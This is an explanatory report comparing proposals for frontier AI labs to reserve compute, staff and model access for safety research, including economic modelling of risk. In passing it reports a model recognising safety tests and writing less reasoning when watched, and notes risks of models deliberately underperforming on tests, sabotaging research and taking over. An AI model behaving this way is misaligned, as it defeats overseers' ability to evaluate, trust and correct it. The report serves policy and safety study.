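# Reserving compute, staff and model access for safety work when frontier AI labs reach capability thresholds

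## What would be reserved, and why at a capability threshold

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. How much they can do in any month depends heavily on their compute, meaning the chips and chip time they have for training, testing and running models. Many of these companies have a safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous levels of model ability and the measures each level triggers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

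Some researchers and policy groups also want the labs to promise resources. When a model reached a stated level of ability, the lab would give safety research, which aims to make models less likely to cause harm, a set share of compute, a group of staff and early access to new models. The promised resources are called a reserve, and the event that activates it is the trigger. The best-known promise of compute to safety, OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent, had no such trigger.

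### How a lab divides its compute

Labs use compute mainly for serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers brings in the revenue and requires inference, which means running a trained model. Capability research improves the next model through training runs and the experiments behind them. Safety research covers alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside it), testing and monitoring.

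Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, sketch a lab that uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers, 64 percent for capability research and 4 percent for research with little effect on capabilities, which would include most safety research. Another 4 percent runs classifiers that screen for misuse, and most of the remainder is idle. The split is illustrative, but known spending also leans towards research. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), research and development accounted for about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, some $8 billion, and the majority of Anthropic's. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites one lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. These spending figures do not separate out safety research.

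A chip that is training a model cannot serve customers at the same time, so more computing power for one use means less for another. Growing fleets have not produced spare chips. OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to an estimated 1.9 a year later, according to Epoch AI. Yet *Is Compute the New Oil?* (Westenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon raised its hourly price for Nvidia's H100 chip from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October. The H100 first shipped in 2022, and an ageing chip would normally get cheaper.

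Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at its COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II data centres, according to SpaceX's May 2026 share prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX is also training its Grok 5 model at COLOSSUS II, and it cannot rent out the compute it keeps for its own research. A lab that takes compute for safety research from the share it sells to customers loses this kind of revenue immediately. If it takes the compute from capability research instead, it delays the models that later revenue depends on.

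A reserve defined as a percentage of "all compute" can include chips that the lab does not control. Some of the compute that serves a lab's customers runs on cloud partners' machines, and Epoch AI notes that the lab may be unable to move it to research. Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research, since an experiment on why a model misreads instructions may make it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean count any work with a capability benefit as capability research, even when it also helps safety. A lab free to choose its own definition could instead label such work as safety research to fill its quota.

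### Thresholds and if-then commitments

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a lab has said it will change what it does. One example is "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. *How to pace the US frontier* uses this threshold in a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Members of the group give median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for reaching it.

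Capability thresholds are part of if-then commitments. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if they are not. In the primer's main example, X is the ability to guide a malicious user through making a chemical or biological weapon with a substantial chance of success. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model.

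Nobody can directly test whether a model has crossed such a line, since the test would involve making the weapon. Developers use easier tests, such as questions on biology and chemistry, and treat a poor score as a sign that the model is still some way from the line. The Carnegie Endowment primer therefore suggests a buffer, so that an if-then commitment takes effect once tests show the capability is near. A reserve triggered by a capability threshold would face the same uncertainty about whether a model had crossed it.

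A reserve would keep the capability trigger but change what the developer promises. In the weapons example, the developer promises a result, a model that does not give the advice, whereas a reserve commits it only to inputs such as compute, staff and model access. This is weaker in one respect, because a lab can use every reserved chip-hour and still end up with nothing that works. But a lab can make this promise even when nobody yet knows which safeguard would be enough, which is roughly the case for AI systems that do AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, has proposed a rule of this kind. It would set thresholds for risky automated research and give any lab that exceeds one incentives to move compute and talent towards safer research or towards spreading existing AI.

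### What a reserve can hold

Proposals specify an amount for compute more often than for any other part of a reserve, usually as a minimum share that must go to a given use. Some safety research needs a great deal of compute. The AI Futures Project mentions both scientific work ahead of time and protection while models are running, such as better monitoring.

Compute is of limited use to a safety team that has to use it on the wrong models. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this problem in its own plan, which would make labs publish the code and results from their safety compute so that they gain nothing by hiding capability research there. It concedes that a lab might respond by keeping its production code and algorithms out of the safety experiments for fear of leaks. The lab would still meet its minimum for safety compute, but the work would be less relevant because the experiments would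 not be on the system it is building.

There is a case for reserving access to checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, often from before the end of training. An early checkpoint gives researchers time with a model before customers or the lab's own engineers come to rely on it. But without compute, researchers can do little more than ask the model questions. For instance, they may need compute to train a model further on the tasks in a test to find out whether it is deliberately underperforming.

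Finding out what a model can do also takes skilled researchers. The Carnegie Endowment primer points out that a model can seem to lack an ability until such researchers prompt it differently, train it differently or give it better tools. Hiring them takes time. The primer quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its safety and security teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next threshold. Building an interpretability team takes longer than reassigning chips, so a lab has to start setting aside staff before the threshold is reached.

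AI labour may loosen this constraint. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute available for inference grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these would let the number of AI workers at a given level grow about 25-fold a year, so a constant share of compute would support a fast-growing research staff. Someone would still have to decide whether to trust that staff's work. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast that checking everything slows the work down, but not doing so may give the AI systems the power to take over.

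### The argument for a trigger

Automated AI research means AI systems designing, coding and testing new AI systems. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter, reprinted in full in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The letter says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warns that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Takeoff is the period in which automated research takes models from roughly expert level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months rather than years. Whether one will happen is uncertain, and Bengio and colleagues regard a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030.

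One reason to reserve resources at a capability threshold is that some dangerous behaviour does not appear until a model is capable enough to produce it. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes safety tests in which OpenAI's Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A team with access only to a model that cannot tell tests from real use could hardly have studied either problem. The advantage of working on more capable models is a matter of degree, since security and monitoring tools carry over from weaker models and need to be built early in any case. Still, researchers probably learn more about dangerous models from an hour with a nearly dangerous model than from an hour with last year's.

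Models at that level can also do some of the safety research. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely increasingly on AI systems. The AI Futures Project argues that a month of delay late in takeoff is worth more than a month early on, because the AI systems available to help are smarter. They are also more dangerous, so the useful models are those that can help but that people can still supervise. The group expects that at some point AI systems will be able to sabotage research or align the next model to themselves instead of to people.

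That period may be short. As an illustration, the AI Futures Project supposes a year and a half at full speed between Automated Coder and AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, though it stresses how uncertain this is. With a year and a half or less, a lab could spend much of that time arguing over budgets. If the period were ten years, the lab could shift resources as it learned, and the case for committing in advance would be much weaker.

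A safety team would struggle to win those arguments, because capability research would be worth more to the lab than ever before. An opinion column, Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, describes a common belief that the first lab with a fully self-improving model will pull permanently ahead. The column doubts this and expects rivals to catch up within a month or two. Labs may also overestimate how far they would fall behind by holding back. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so giving up a large share of compute loses less ground than one might expect. But a lab's decisions will depend more on what its leaders believe than on whether they are right. Leaders also face smaller threats than permanent defeat. Rodriguez observes that each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors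 and researchers with a better model.

Labs have reason to commit in advance because it is easier to give up future compute than compute they could use immediately. At the threshold, the same compute will be at its most valuable, and a lab deciding then would have stronger reasons to keep it for capability research. An early promise is meant to bind the lab at that point, but it can do so only if the lab would lose something by breaking it.

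There are two more practical reasons. Fist, Khan and colleagues favour a rule that reallocates resources at a threshold, but write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that it will be impossible to implement without preparation now. A conditional promise is also easier to agree on, as the Carnegie Endowment primer argues for if-then commitments in general. People who expect the capability soon get safeguards soon, and people who never expect it can sign believing they are agreeing to little beyond some testing.

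### A steady share, or a stop

Some would rather not wait for a threshold. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) distinguishes unconditional from conditional "pacing", which means delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. Unconditional pacing applies the same restriction throughout, such as a 10 percent cap on compute for AI research and development. Conditional pacing depends on a risk assessment or a threshold, so it may restrict one company and not another. Pacing aims to slow capabilities, while a reserve aims to add safety research. Because chips are limited, though, pacing can free some for safety research, and a reserve can leave fewer for capabilities work. A reserve can likewise apply throughout or depend on a risk assessment or threshold.

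The main worry about waiting for a capability threshold is that the reservation might never be triggered. The AI Futures Project gives two ways this could happen: the government could change its mind, or models could pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees they have reached the chosen one. Starting early also sets a precedent and gives companies and auditors practice, and the group recommends piloting a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent now. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) had already argued for spending before an accident or misuse alerts the public.

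However, the AI Futures Project admits that a constant limit on research compute gains most of its extra time at relatively low capability levels, where that time is least useful. The choice depends largely on how much one trusts the tests. Astra's behaviour complicates the case for a trigger, because a model that recognises a test is a good reason to concentrate safety research on the newest models, but also a reason to doubt that testing will show when they have crossed a threshold. Reserving a modest minimum now and a larger one at the threshold would at least keep some resources for safety work if the trigger failed.

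The other objection is that a lab unsure whether its model is dangerous should stop. Under the Carnegie Endowment primer's version of an if-then commitment, a developer without adequate safeguards stops, whereas a lab with a reserve keeps building while it puts more effort into studying the danger. Even people who favour reallocation doubt it is enough. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, their term for runaway automated research, by about a year. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something stronger. One candidate is the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause frontier research for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

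Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers a pause a blunder if development later resumes from a worse position. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more open to restraint, but says the hard questions are whether it is feasible and desirable in practice, above all between countries. A single lab can pause briefly, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it suspended its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests, a step Rodriguez says AI companies almost never take.

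A pause also leaves open how labs use their chips in the meantime. In the simplest pause the AI Futures Project describes, labs may use their compute only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. The group would like to reserve a share for safety research, but that would require distinguishing safety research from capability research, which the simple rule avoids. Without such a share, a lab would gain time but have no compute of its own for safety research.

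## Proposals for how much to reserve, when and for whom

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024 by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This early proposal for a fixed share applied regardless of what AI models could do.

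Reserving a third of a lab's research budget for safety would leave twice as much for capability research. Safety's share of the lab's total compute would be less than a third, because serving customers falls outside the research budget. About half of OpenAI's 2025 compute spending went to research and development, so the rule would have given safety roughly 17 percent of the total. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative lab, where all research takes 68 percent of compute, safety would receive about 23 percent.

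### The AI Futures Project's floors

The AI Futures Project goes much further in its August 2026 plan, which it wrote in less than a week after the employees' open letter and calls tentative. In rough order, the US government would begin with a temporary pause if it needed one, then impose either minimum shares of compute or a limit on which models may do AI research, and eventually cap the risk that each lab may run.

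The group proposes reserving compute for safety research by setting minimum shares. In its example, each frontier lab would use at least 70 percent of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The customer minimum would let labs keep earning money, and it would be enough to slow capability progress even without a safety minimum. The group combines the two to balance feasibility against safety.

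Both floors are shares of all the lab's compute, and together they would cut capability research far more than the one-third rule would. Larsen and Dean's illustrative lab would have to reduce capability research from 64 percent of its compute to 5 percent, while research with little effect on capabilities could rise from 4 percent to 25 percent. Safety research would end up with five times as much compute as capability research, compared with half as much under the one-third rule.

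A reserve set as a percentage also grows with the lab's stock of chips. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2025, and if it tripled again, 5 percent of the new total would equal about 15 percent of the old one. The AI Futures Project lists absolute limits, taxes and subsidies as alternatives but builds its plan on percentages.

The group suggests starting with a safety floor of about 5 percent rather than 25 percent. At that level, little would go wrong even if labs effectively used the whole reserve for capabilities. The government would raise the floor once the arrangement was producing safety results without much capability progress. Work would have to be published to count toward the floor, with some exceptions, so auditors would not have to decide whether each experiment is really about safety.

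The lab could do this research itself or donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits. If it donated the compute, people with no stake in the lab's next product would do the work. But the floor would not give the nonprofits access to the lab's models.

The customer floor needs rules to close a loophole. A lab could have another company generate training data with the lab's models and then buy the data back. This would count as outside business even though it helped train the lab's next model. The group therefore proposes that labs agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check that the customers were real.

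The group is confident that strict limits should apply from roughly Automated Coder, the point at which software engineering is fully automated, but its members disagree about whether to impose them today. Once the floors were in force, the government would measure the labs' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the percentages. A lab might make its models underperform on the tests to avoid a harsher split, so the auditors would also have to check the lab's training for signs of this.

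The plan has no end date, but competition with China would limit how long it could last. The group puts the US lead in raw capability at about four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, since much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. Domestic limits could therefore provide at most about a year of extra time. The government could relax them if China were about to overtake the US, but no lab could end them alone.

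### What the simulation assumes and finds

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of the floors with its own forecasting model of AI progress, using the median assumptions of two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In the simulation, the full floors begin at Automated Coder and leave 5 percent of compute for capability research, including training, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The group also assumes that safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so the simulated lab advances as if it gave capability research 10 percent. A 90 percent customer floor with no safety floor would have the same effect.

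The floors slow progress, mostly at the lower capability levels. An earlier start adds more time before Automated Coder but less during the takeoff that follows. The group does not know whether an earlier or later start is better, because that depends on which capability levels carry most of the danger.

The simulation estimates the speed of progress but not how much safer models would become if labs spent 25 percent of their compute on safety. Its results also depend on the assumption that only a fifth of safety compute benefits capabilities. That share looks low, since the group itself expects most research to mix safety and capabilities. If half of the safety compute benefited capabilities, capability research would have the equivalent of 17.5 percent of the lab's compute instead of 10, and the floors would slow capability progress less.

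The group also modelled a rule based on model age instead of compute, under which labs could use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Compared with the floors, this allows faster progress at lower capability levels and forces slower progress at higher ones. It also has more effect if takeoff is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then much further behind the newest one. People who doubt that takeoff will be fast might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow labs only slightly.

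Ideally, the nine-month rule would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research. Safety researchers could then use the newest model months before capability researchers, which amounts to a reserve of model access. But it would again be difficult to tell the two kinds of research apart. The group mentions one solution, which is to combine the rule with a safety floor and ban safety research on the rest of the lab's compute, so that the floor would also be the maximum.

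The group would most like to reach a regime with no fixed shares for safety work. Outside assessors would estimate each lab's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it, at about 1 percent a month in the group's example. Each lab would choose its own mix of monitoring, safer but less efficient designs, and slower development to stay under the cap. The group admits that this rewards work that lowers risk soon and may neglect long-run alignment research, which is a good reason to keep a minimum share for safety work even under a risk cap.

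### The Institute for Progress: a threshold without a number

The open letter asked for less than the AI Futures Project proposes. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter does not ask any company to slow down now, only for the US government to help build the tools to do so. The Institute for Progress's August 2026 plan is closer to that request, and it specifies a trigger but not what share to reserve.

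The trigger would be thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated AI research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, would set them after consulting the labs, chip companies and outside testers. Its guidelines would also cover how to split resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment, how to move researchers and compute, and how to keep the labs commercially viable during the shift.

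Once a lab crossed a threshold, the government would consider ways to redirect the lab's compute and staff. They could be used to make models safer or to make society more resilient to AI's capabilities, for example through better defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses. They could also be used to expand the use of existing AI, either by serving more customers or by building applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

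This makes the plan easier for a lab to accept but weakens it as a reserve for safety. A lab could take compute away from risky research, sell all of it to customers and give none to safety work. The AI Futures Project avoids this by setting separate minimums for customers and for safety research.

The Institute for Progress does not ask labs or the government to commit to any particular guidelines. It expects most of the benefit to come from planning in advance for very rapid progress, and says nobody needs to follow its approach exactly. Fist and colleagues, who wrote its plan, are also unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the downsides, especially if the government regulates badly. Their caution is reasonable for a plan meant to be worth carrying out even if automated research proves harmless. But without a commitment, a lab's safety team could not count on receiving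 compute, staff or model access when the lab reached the threshold.

Some help could come before labs reach a capability threshold. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to sign contracts with frontier labs that might include compute subsidies for their alignment teams. It recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the whole agency, about 1 percent of what OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2025. A subsidy from that budget might matter to a small team but would hardly change how a lab divides its compute.

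### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's own steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the letter's signatories, has proposed slowing down to gain time for safety work. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if labs use it to advance alignment. In 2023, by contrast, the models were too weak for a pause to achieve much.

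The September essay proposes three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek similar terms with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Coordination between companies is harder to promise because some forms raise legal problems and need government support.

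Amodei's follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation and some further steps that Anthropic would take voluntarily. One is that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, whatever its capabilities, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to improve future models' capabilities. Safety research is exempt, so for two weeks Anthropic's safety staff could work with a model that its capability researchers could not use for their main purpose.

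Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and says that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. The AI Futures Project's version of the rule would last nine months. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) finds a 14-day wait badly inadequate. It supposes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. One wait per generation would total 84 days at 14 days each, or 12 to 18 months at 60 to 90 days each. The longer total is at least close to the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

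Even these totals are probably too high, because Anthropic can keep using its older models for capability research during each wait, and a new model might take some days to come into full use anyway. Judging by the gap between 14 days and 60, a lab may also be willing to do much less alone than it would accept as a rule for everyone. Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment, and only the company's word prevents Anthropic from ending it.

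Anthropic has also transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. More than 100 others are now following, including senior technical leaders. The company has delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times reports that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January.

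The transfers take people directly from capability work, which a compute floor would not necessarily do. But Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and the transfers are part of the same effort. Anthropic's leaders chose the timing, whereas a reserve would have to produce the same result even when they did not want it.

### What a lab might give without a law

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, starts from how much a lab or government is likely to be willing to do about the risk. The scenarios range from strong international cooperation to a lab whose leaders barely care about it. Greenblatt uses them as planning assumptions and does not ask labs to pledge to follow any of them.

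Most of the plans measure effort in time. In Plan A, an international agreement allows about ten years of slower development with heavy investment in safety. In Plan B, the US government prioritizes extending American labs' lead, which leaves one to three years for work on misalignment. In Plan C, there is little government help, but the leading lab is two to nine months ahead of less careful rivals and is willing to spend much of that lead on safety.

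Greenblatt gives a share of compute only for Plan D. Under that plan, the lab's leaders do not take misalignment very seriously in practice, but 10 to 30 employees do, and they have enough support to get about 3 percent of the lab's compute for well-targeted work. The AI Futures Project would start its safety floor at 5 percent, which would add little to the compute Greenblatt expects these employees to get. The floor's main benefit would be to protect their compute, which they could otherwise lose whenever managers needed the chips.

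Labs could also pledge part of their AI labour (the work their models can do in a given period) to defence, for example to alignment and control research, policy design, or securing important computer systems. A lab could write the pledge into its charter, or give control of a fraction of this labour to a body responsible for safety. There is no agreed percentage.

A pledge to reserve a share of AI labour for safety keeps its relative size as models improve, and it is closer to what safety work needs than a pledge of a number of chips. It is also harder to check, because a lab could give safety 10 percent of the text its models produce but less than 10 percent of their useful work if it used last year's model for safety and the newest for capability research. A meaningful pledge would have to specify which models do the safety work. It would also put the lab at a disadvantage against rivals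 that promised nothing, unless they all agreed to it, perhaps through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum.

### Who is bound, and what is reserved besides compute

Most of the proposals for large reserves depend on governments. The AI Futures Project assumes the US federal government would enforce its floors, though it thinks an agreement between companies or enforcement by a state might be enough for some of its proposals. The Institute for Progress relies on government incentives, and Greenblatt's Plans A and B need governments to act. A lab could, on its own, adopt the one-third budget rule, a pledge of AI labour or a waiting period. Of these, Anthropic has adopted only the waiting period, and a much shorter one than its chief executive recommends.

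Staff get less attention than compute. The Institute for Progress would move researchers along with chips, and Greenblatt's Plan D specifies a number of people, but the AI Futures Project's floors leave staffing to the lab. A lab could meet the 25 percent floor with a safety team too small to use the compute well, unless it gave the excess to nonprofits.

The waiting periods reserve access only to finished models. Amodei's proposal comes closest to covering checkpoints, since its embedded evaluators would help assess both how a lab trains its models and the resulting models. But those evaluators are outsiders, and their access would not entitle the lab's own safety team to an early version.

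| Proposal | Trigger | Share, and of what | Duration | Eligible work and who receives it | Who can end it | Staff or model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | None | At least a third of AI research budgets | Open-ended | Safety and ethical use; funders choose who receives it | Companies and public funders | Budget can pay for staff |
| AI Futures Project: floors | Roughly Automated Coder, with pilots now | 25% of all compute for safety (5% at first); 70% for outside customers | Open-ended, but about a year at most because of China | Published safety research, by the lab or by nonprofits | US government | Neither |
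| AI Futures Project: model-age limit | Roughly Automated Coder | No share | Nine months for each model | Ideally exempts testing, monitoring and safety research | US government | Early use of new models for exempt work |
| Institute for Progress | Risk thresholds for automated AI research | Left to CAISI's guidelines | Left open | Safety, resilience or wider use of existing AI | US government | Staff as well as compute |
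| Amodei: waiting period | Each new frontier model | No share | 14 days at Anthropic; 60 to 90 recommended | Anything except research to improve capabilities | Anthropic, unless it becomes law | Early use of new models |
| Greenblatt: Plan C | Leaders willing to act on the risk | Much of a lead of two to nine months | Until the lead is spent | Work on misalignment at the leading lab | The lab | Depends on the lab |
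| Greenblatt: Plan D | None | About 3% of compute | As long as managers allow it | Well-targeted work on misalignment by concerned employees | The lab | 10 to 30 staff |
| Pledge of AI labour | None fixed | Unspecified part of the work a lab's models can do | Set by the lab | Alignment, control, policy and defensive technology | The lab, or a safety body it empowers | Depends on which models do the work |

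## What economic models say a reserve buys and costs

The AI Futures Project simulated how much its floors would slow capability progress, but not how much they would reduce risk. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates the risk directly in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Gan models one lab dividing its compute during takeoff, under a regulator who wants to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, without taking too much from customers. Many of the inputs are guesses, so the resulting probabilities deserve little trust by themselves, but the model is useful for showing which assumptions the case for a reserve depends on.

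### How the model works

The lab gives a share x of its compute to capability research, s to safety research and i to customers:

x + s + i = 1

Without a reserve, x is 50 percent, s is 5 percent and i is 45 percent. Gan calls this full speed. The lab's total compute, K, doubles every six months, so a constant share means a growing number of chips.

Capability, F, runs from 0 at Automated Coder to 1 at AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. It rises at the rate

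dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here xK is the compute used for capability research. Because of the square root, the lab has to quadruple that compute to double its pace. The term φ(F) is the help researchers get from their own models, and it grows tenfold over the takeoff. As a result, at full speed the lab needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range but only 3 months to cover the second.

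Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ × y(s), where y(s) = ½ + ½√(s/0.05)

The constant σ is the knowledge that a month of safety research adds at the usual 5 percent share. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from studying models the lab already uses. The other half grows with the safety share, but with diminishing returns, so doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

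The hazard, λ, is roughly the chance of catastrophe in a given month:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

State risk, h(F), is the danger of having a model of that capability around for a month. Step risk, k(F), is the danger of moving up to a stronger model, and it depends on how far capability rises but not on how fast. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. At Gan's value of σ, 0.086 a month, one month of ordinary safety research removes about 8 percent of all later danger. The sum of λ over the takeoff is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

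In this model, slowing capability research gives knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the lab to state risk for longer at each level.

Customers get services worth √(quality × iK) a month, so the less compute they have left, the more value they lose with each further unit taken away. In Gan's main results, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during a full-speed takeoff, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the lab.

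### Where the numbers come from

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project example |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project example |
| Chance of catastrophe under a cap on risk | 40% | AI Futures Project example, which Gan treats as the effect of a 12-month pause |
| Longest delay allowed | 12 months | AI Futures Project estimate of how long China would need to catch up |
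| Shares at full speed | 50% capability research, 5% safety, 45% customers | Assumed |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed |
| Effect of better models on research speed and service quality | Tenfold by the end | Assumed |
| Safety learning that needs no compute | Half, at the usual safety share | Assumed |
| Danger at full speed | Half state risk; three quarters of the total in the second half of the capability range | Assumed |
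| Limit on lost services | 11.5% | Chosen by Gan |

The AI Futures Project's figures are only examples, but the starting risk matters less than one might expect, because the model's results scale with it. The best customer-funded plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower.

The 40 percent figure has more influence because it determines how productive safety research is in the model. Gan treats it as the risk remaining after a 12-month pause at Automated Coder, with compute frozen and safety research keeping its usual share, and solves for the σ that would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. But the AI Futures Project's cap would also give labs reason to monitor their models more closely and choose safer designs. Gan's method attributes the whole reduction to research time, so it may overstate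 how productive safety research is. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, the best customer-funded plan would leave a 58 percent chance of catastrophe.

### A worked example

If the lab moves 10 percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety, capability research falls from 50 to 40 percent, safety rises from 5 to 15 percent, and the share serving customers stays at 45 percent.

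At any given date and level of capability, research now runs at √(40/50) = 0.894 of its former pace, or about 11 percent slower. The delay is less than 11 percent of the takeoff because the lab's compute keeps growing. Compute doubles every 6 months, so its square root, which sets the pace, doubles every 12. On that scale, the full-speed lab has done 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units of work by month 18. The slower lab does the same work at 0.894 of the rate, so it finishes when 2^(t/12) − 1 = 1.83/0.894 = 2.04, which gives t = 19.3 months, a delay of about 1.3 months.

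Tripling the compute for safety raises the rate of safety learning by 37 percent, since ½ + ½√(0.15/0.05) = 1.37.

By the end of takeoff, the lab's safety knowledge is 0.086 × 1.37 × 19.3 = 2.27, compared with 1.55 at full speed. The difference of 0.72 roughly halves the danger from the final model. About four fifths of that difference comes from faster learning and a fifth from the delay. Over the whole takeoff, the hazard equation gives a probability of catastrophe of about 53 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

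### What different reserves achieve

If the compute comes from customers instead, safety research can rise to 14.8 percent of the total before reaching the limit on lost services. Customers' share falls to 35.2 percent and capability research stays at 50 percent, so nothing is delayed. Holding these shares constant cuts the risk from 75 to 57.7 percent.

Using more of the safety compute early lowers the risk further for the same loss to customers. The best two-stage plan gives safety research 25.8 percent of compute until the lab has covered 30 percent of the capability range, then 5 percent, and lowers the risk to 52.1 percent. The best twelve-stage plan starts with more than a third of compute in safety research, steps down to 5 percent by the middle of the range, and lowers the risk to 51.0 percent. Safety knowledge gained early protects the lab from then on, and customers lose less when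 models are weaker and compute is scarcer.

"Early" here means early in capability more than early in time. The first half of the capability range takes 15 of the 18 months, so even the twelve-stage plan gives safety research extra compute for most of the takeoff.

All these plans leave the risk of disaster at about 50 percent. Much larger sacrifices would reduce it further. If customers could lose 69 percent of their takeoff services and the lab could also cut capability research, the best plan would lower the risk to between 15 and 21 percent, depending on how much compute customers could use afterwards.

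Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), uses the same model to test a rule close to the AI Futures Project's floors. Safety research gets 25 percent of compute, capability research gets 7.7 percent, and customers get the rest. Takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18, and the risk falls by 59 points to about 16 percent. Across ten versions of how safety research might work, the fall ranges from 15 to 71 points, though the delay is a year in every version. The floors look worthwhile across that whole range, but it is too wide to support a claim about how safe takeoff would be with them.

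### Whether customers or capability research should pay

Taking a percentage point of compute from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than taking it from customers, because slower capability progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But the delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up once takeoff is over.

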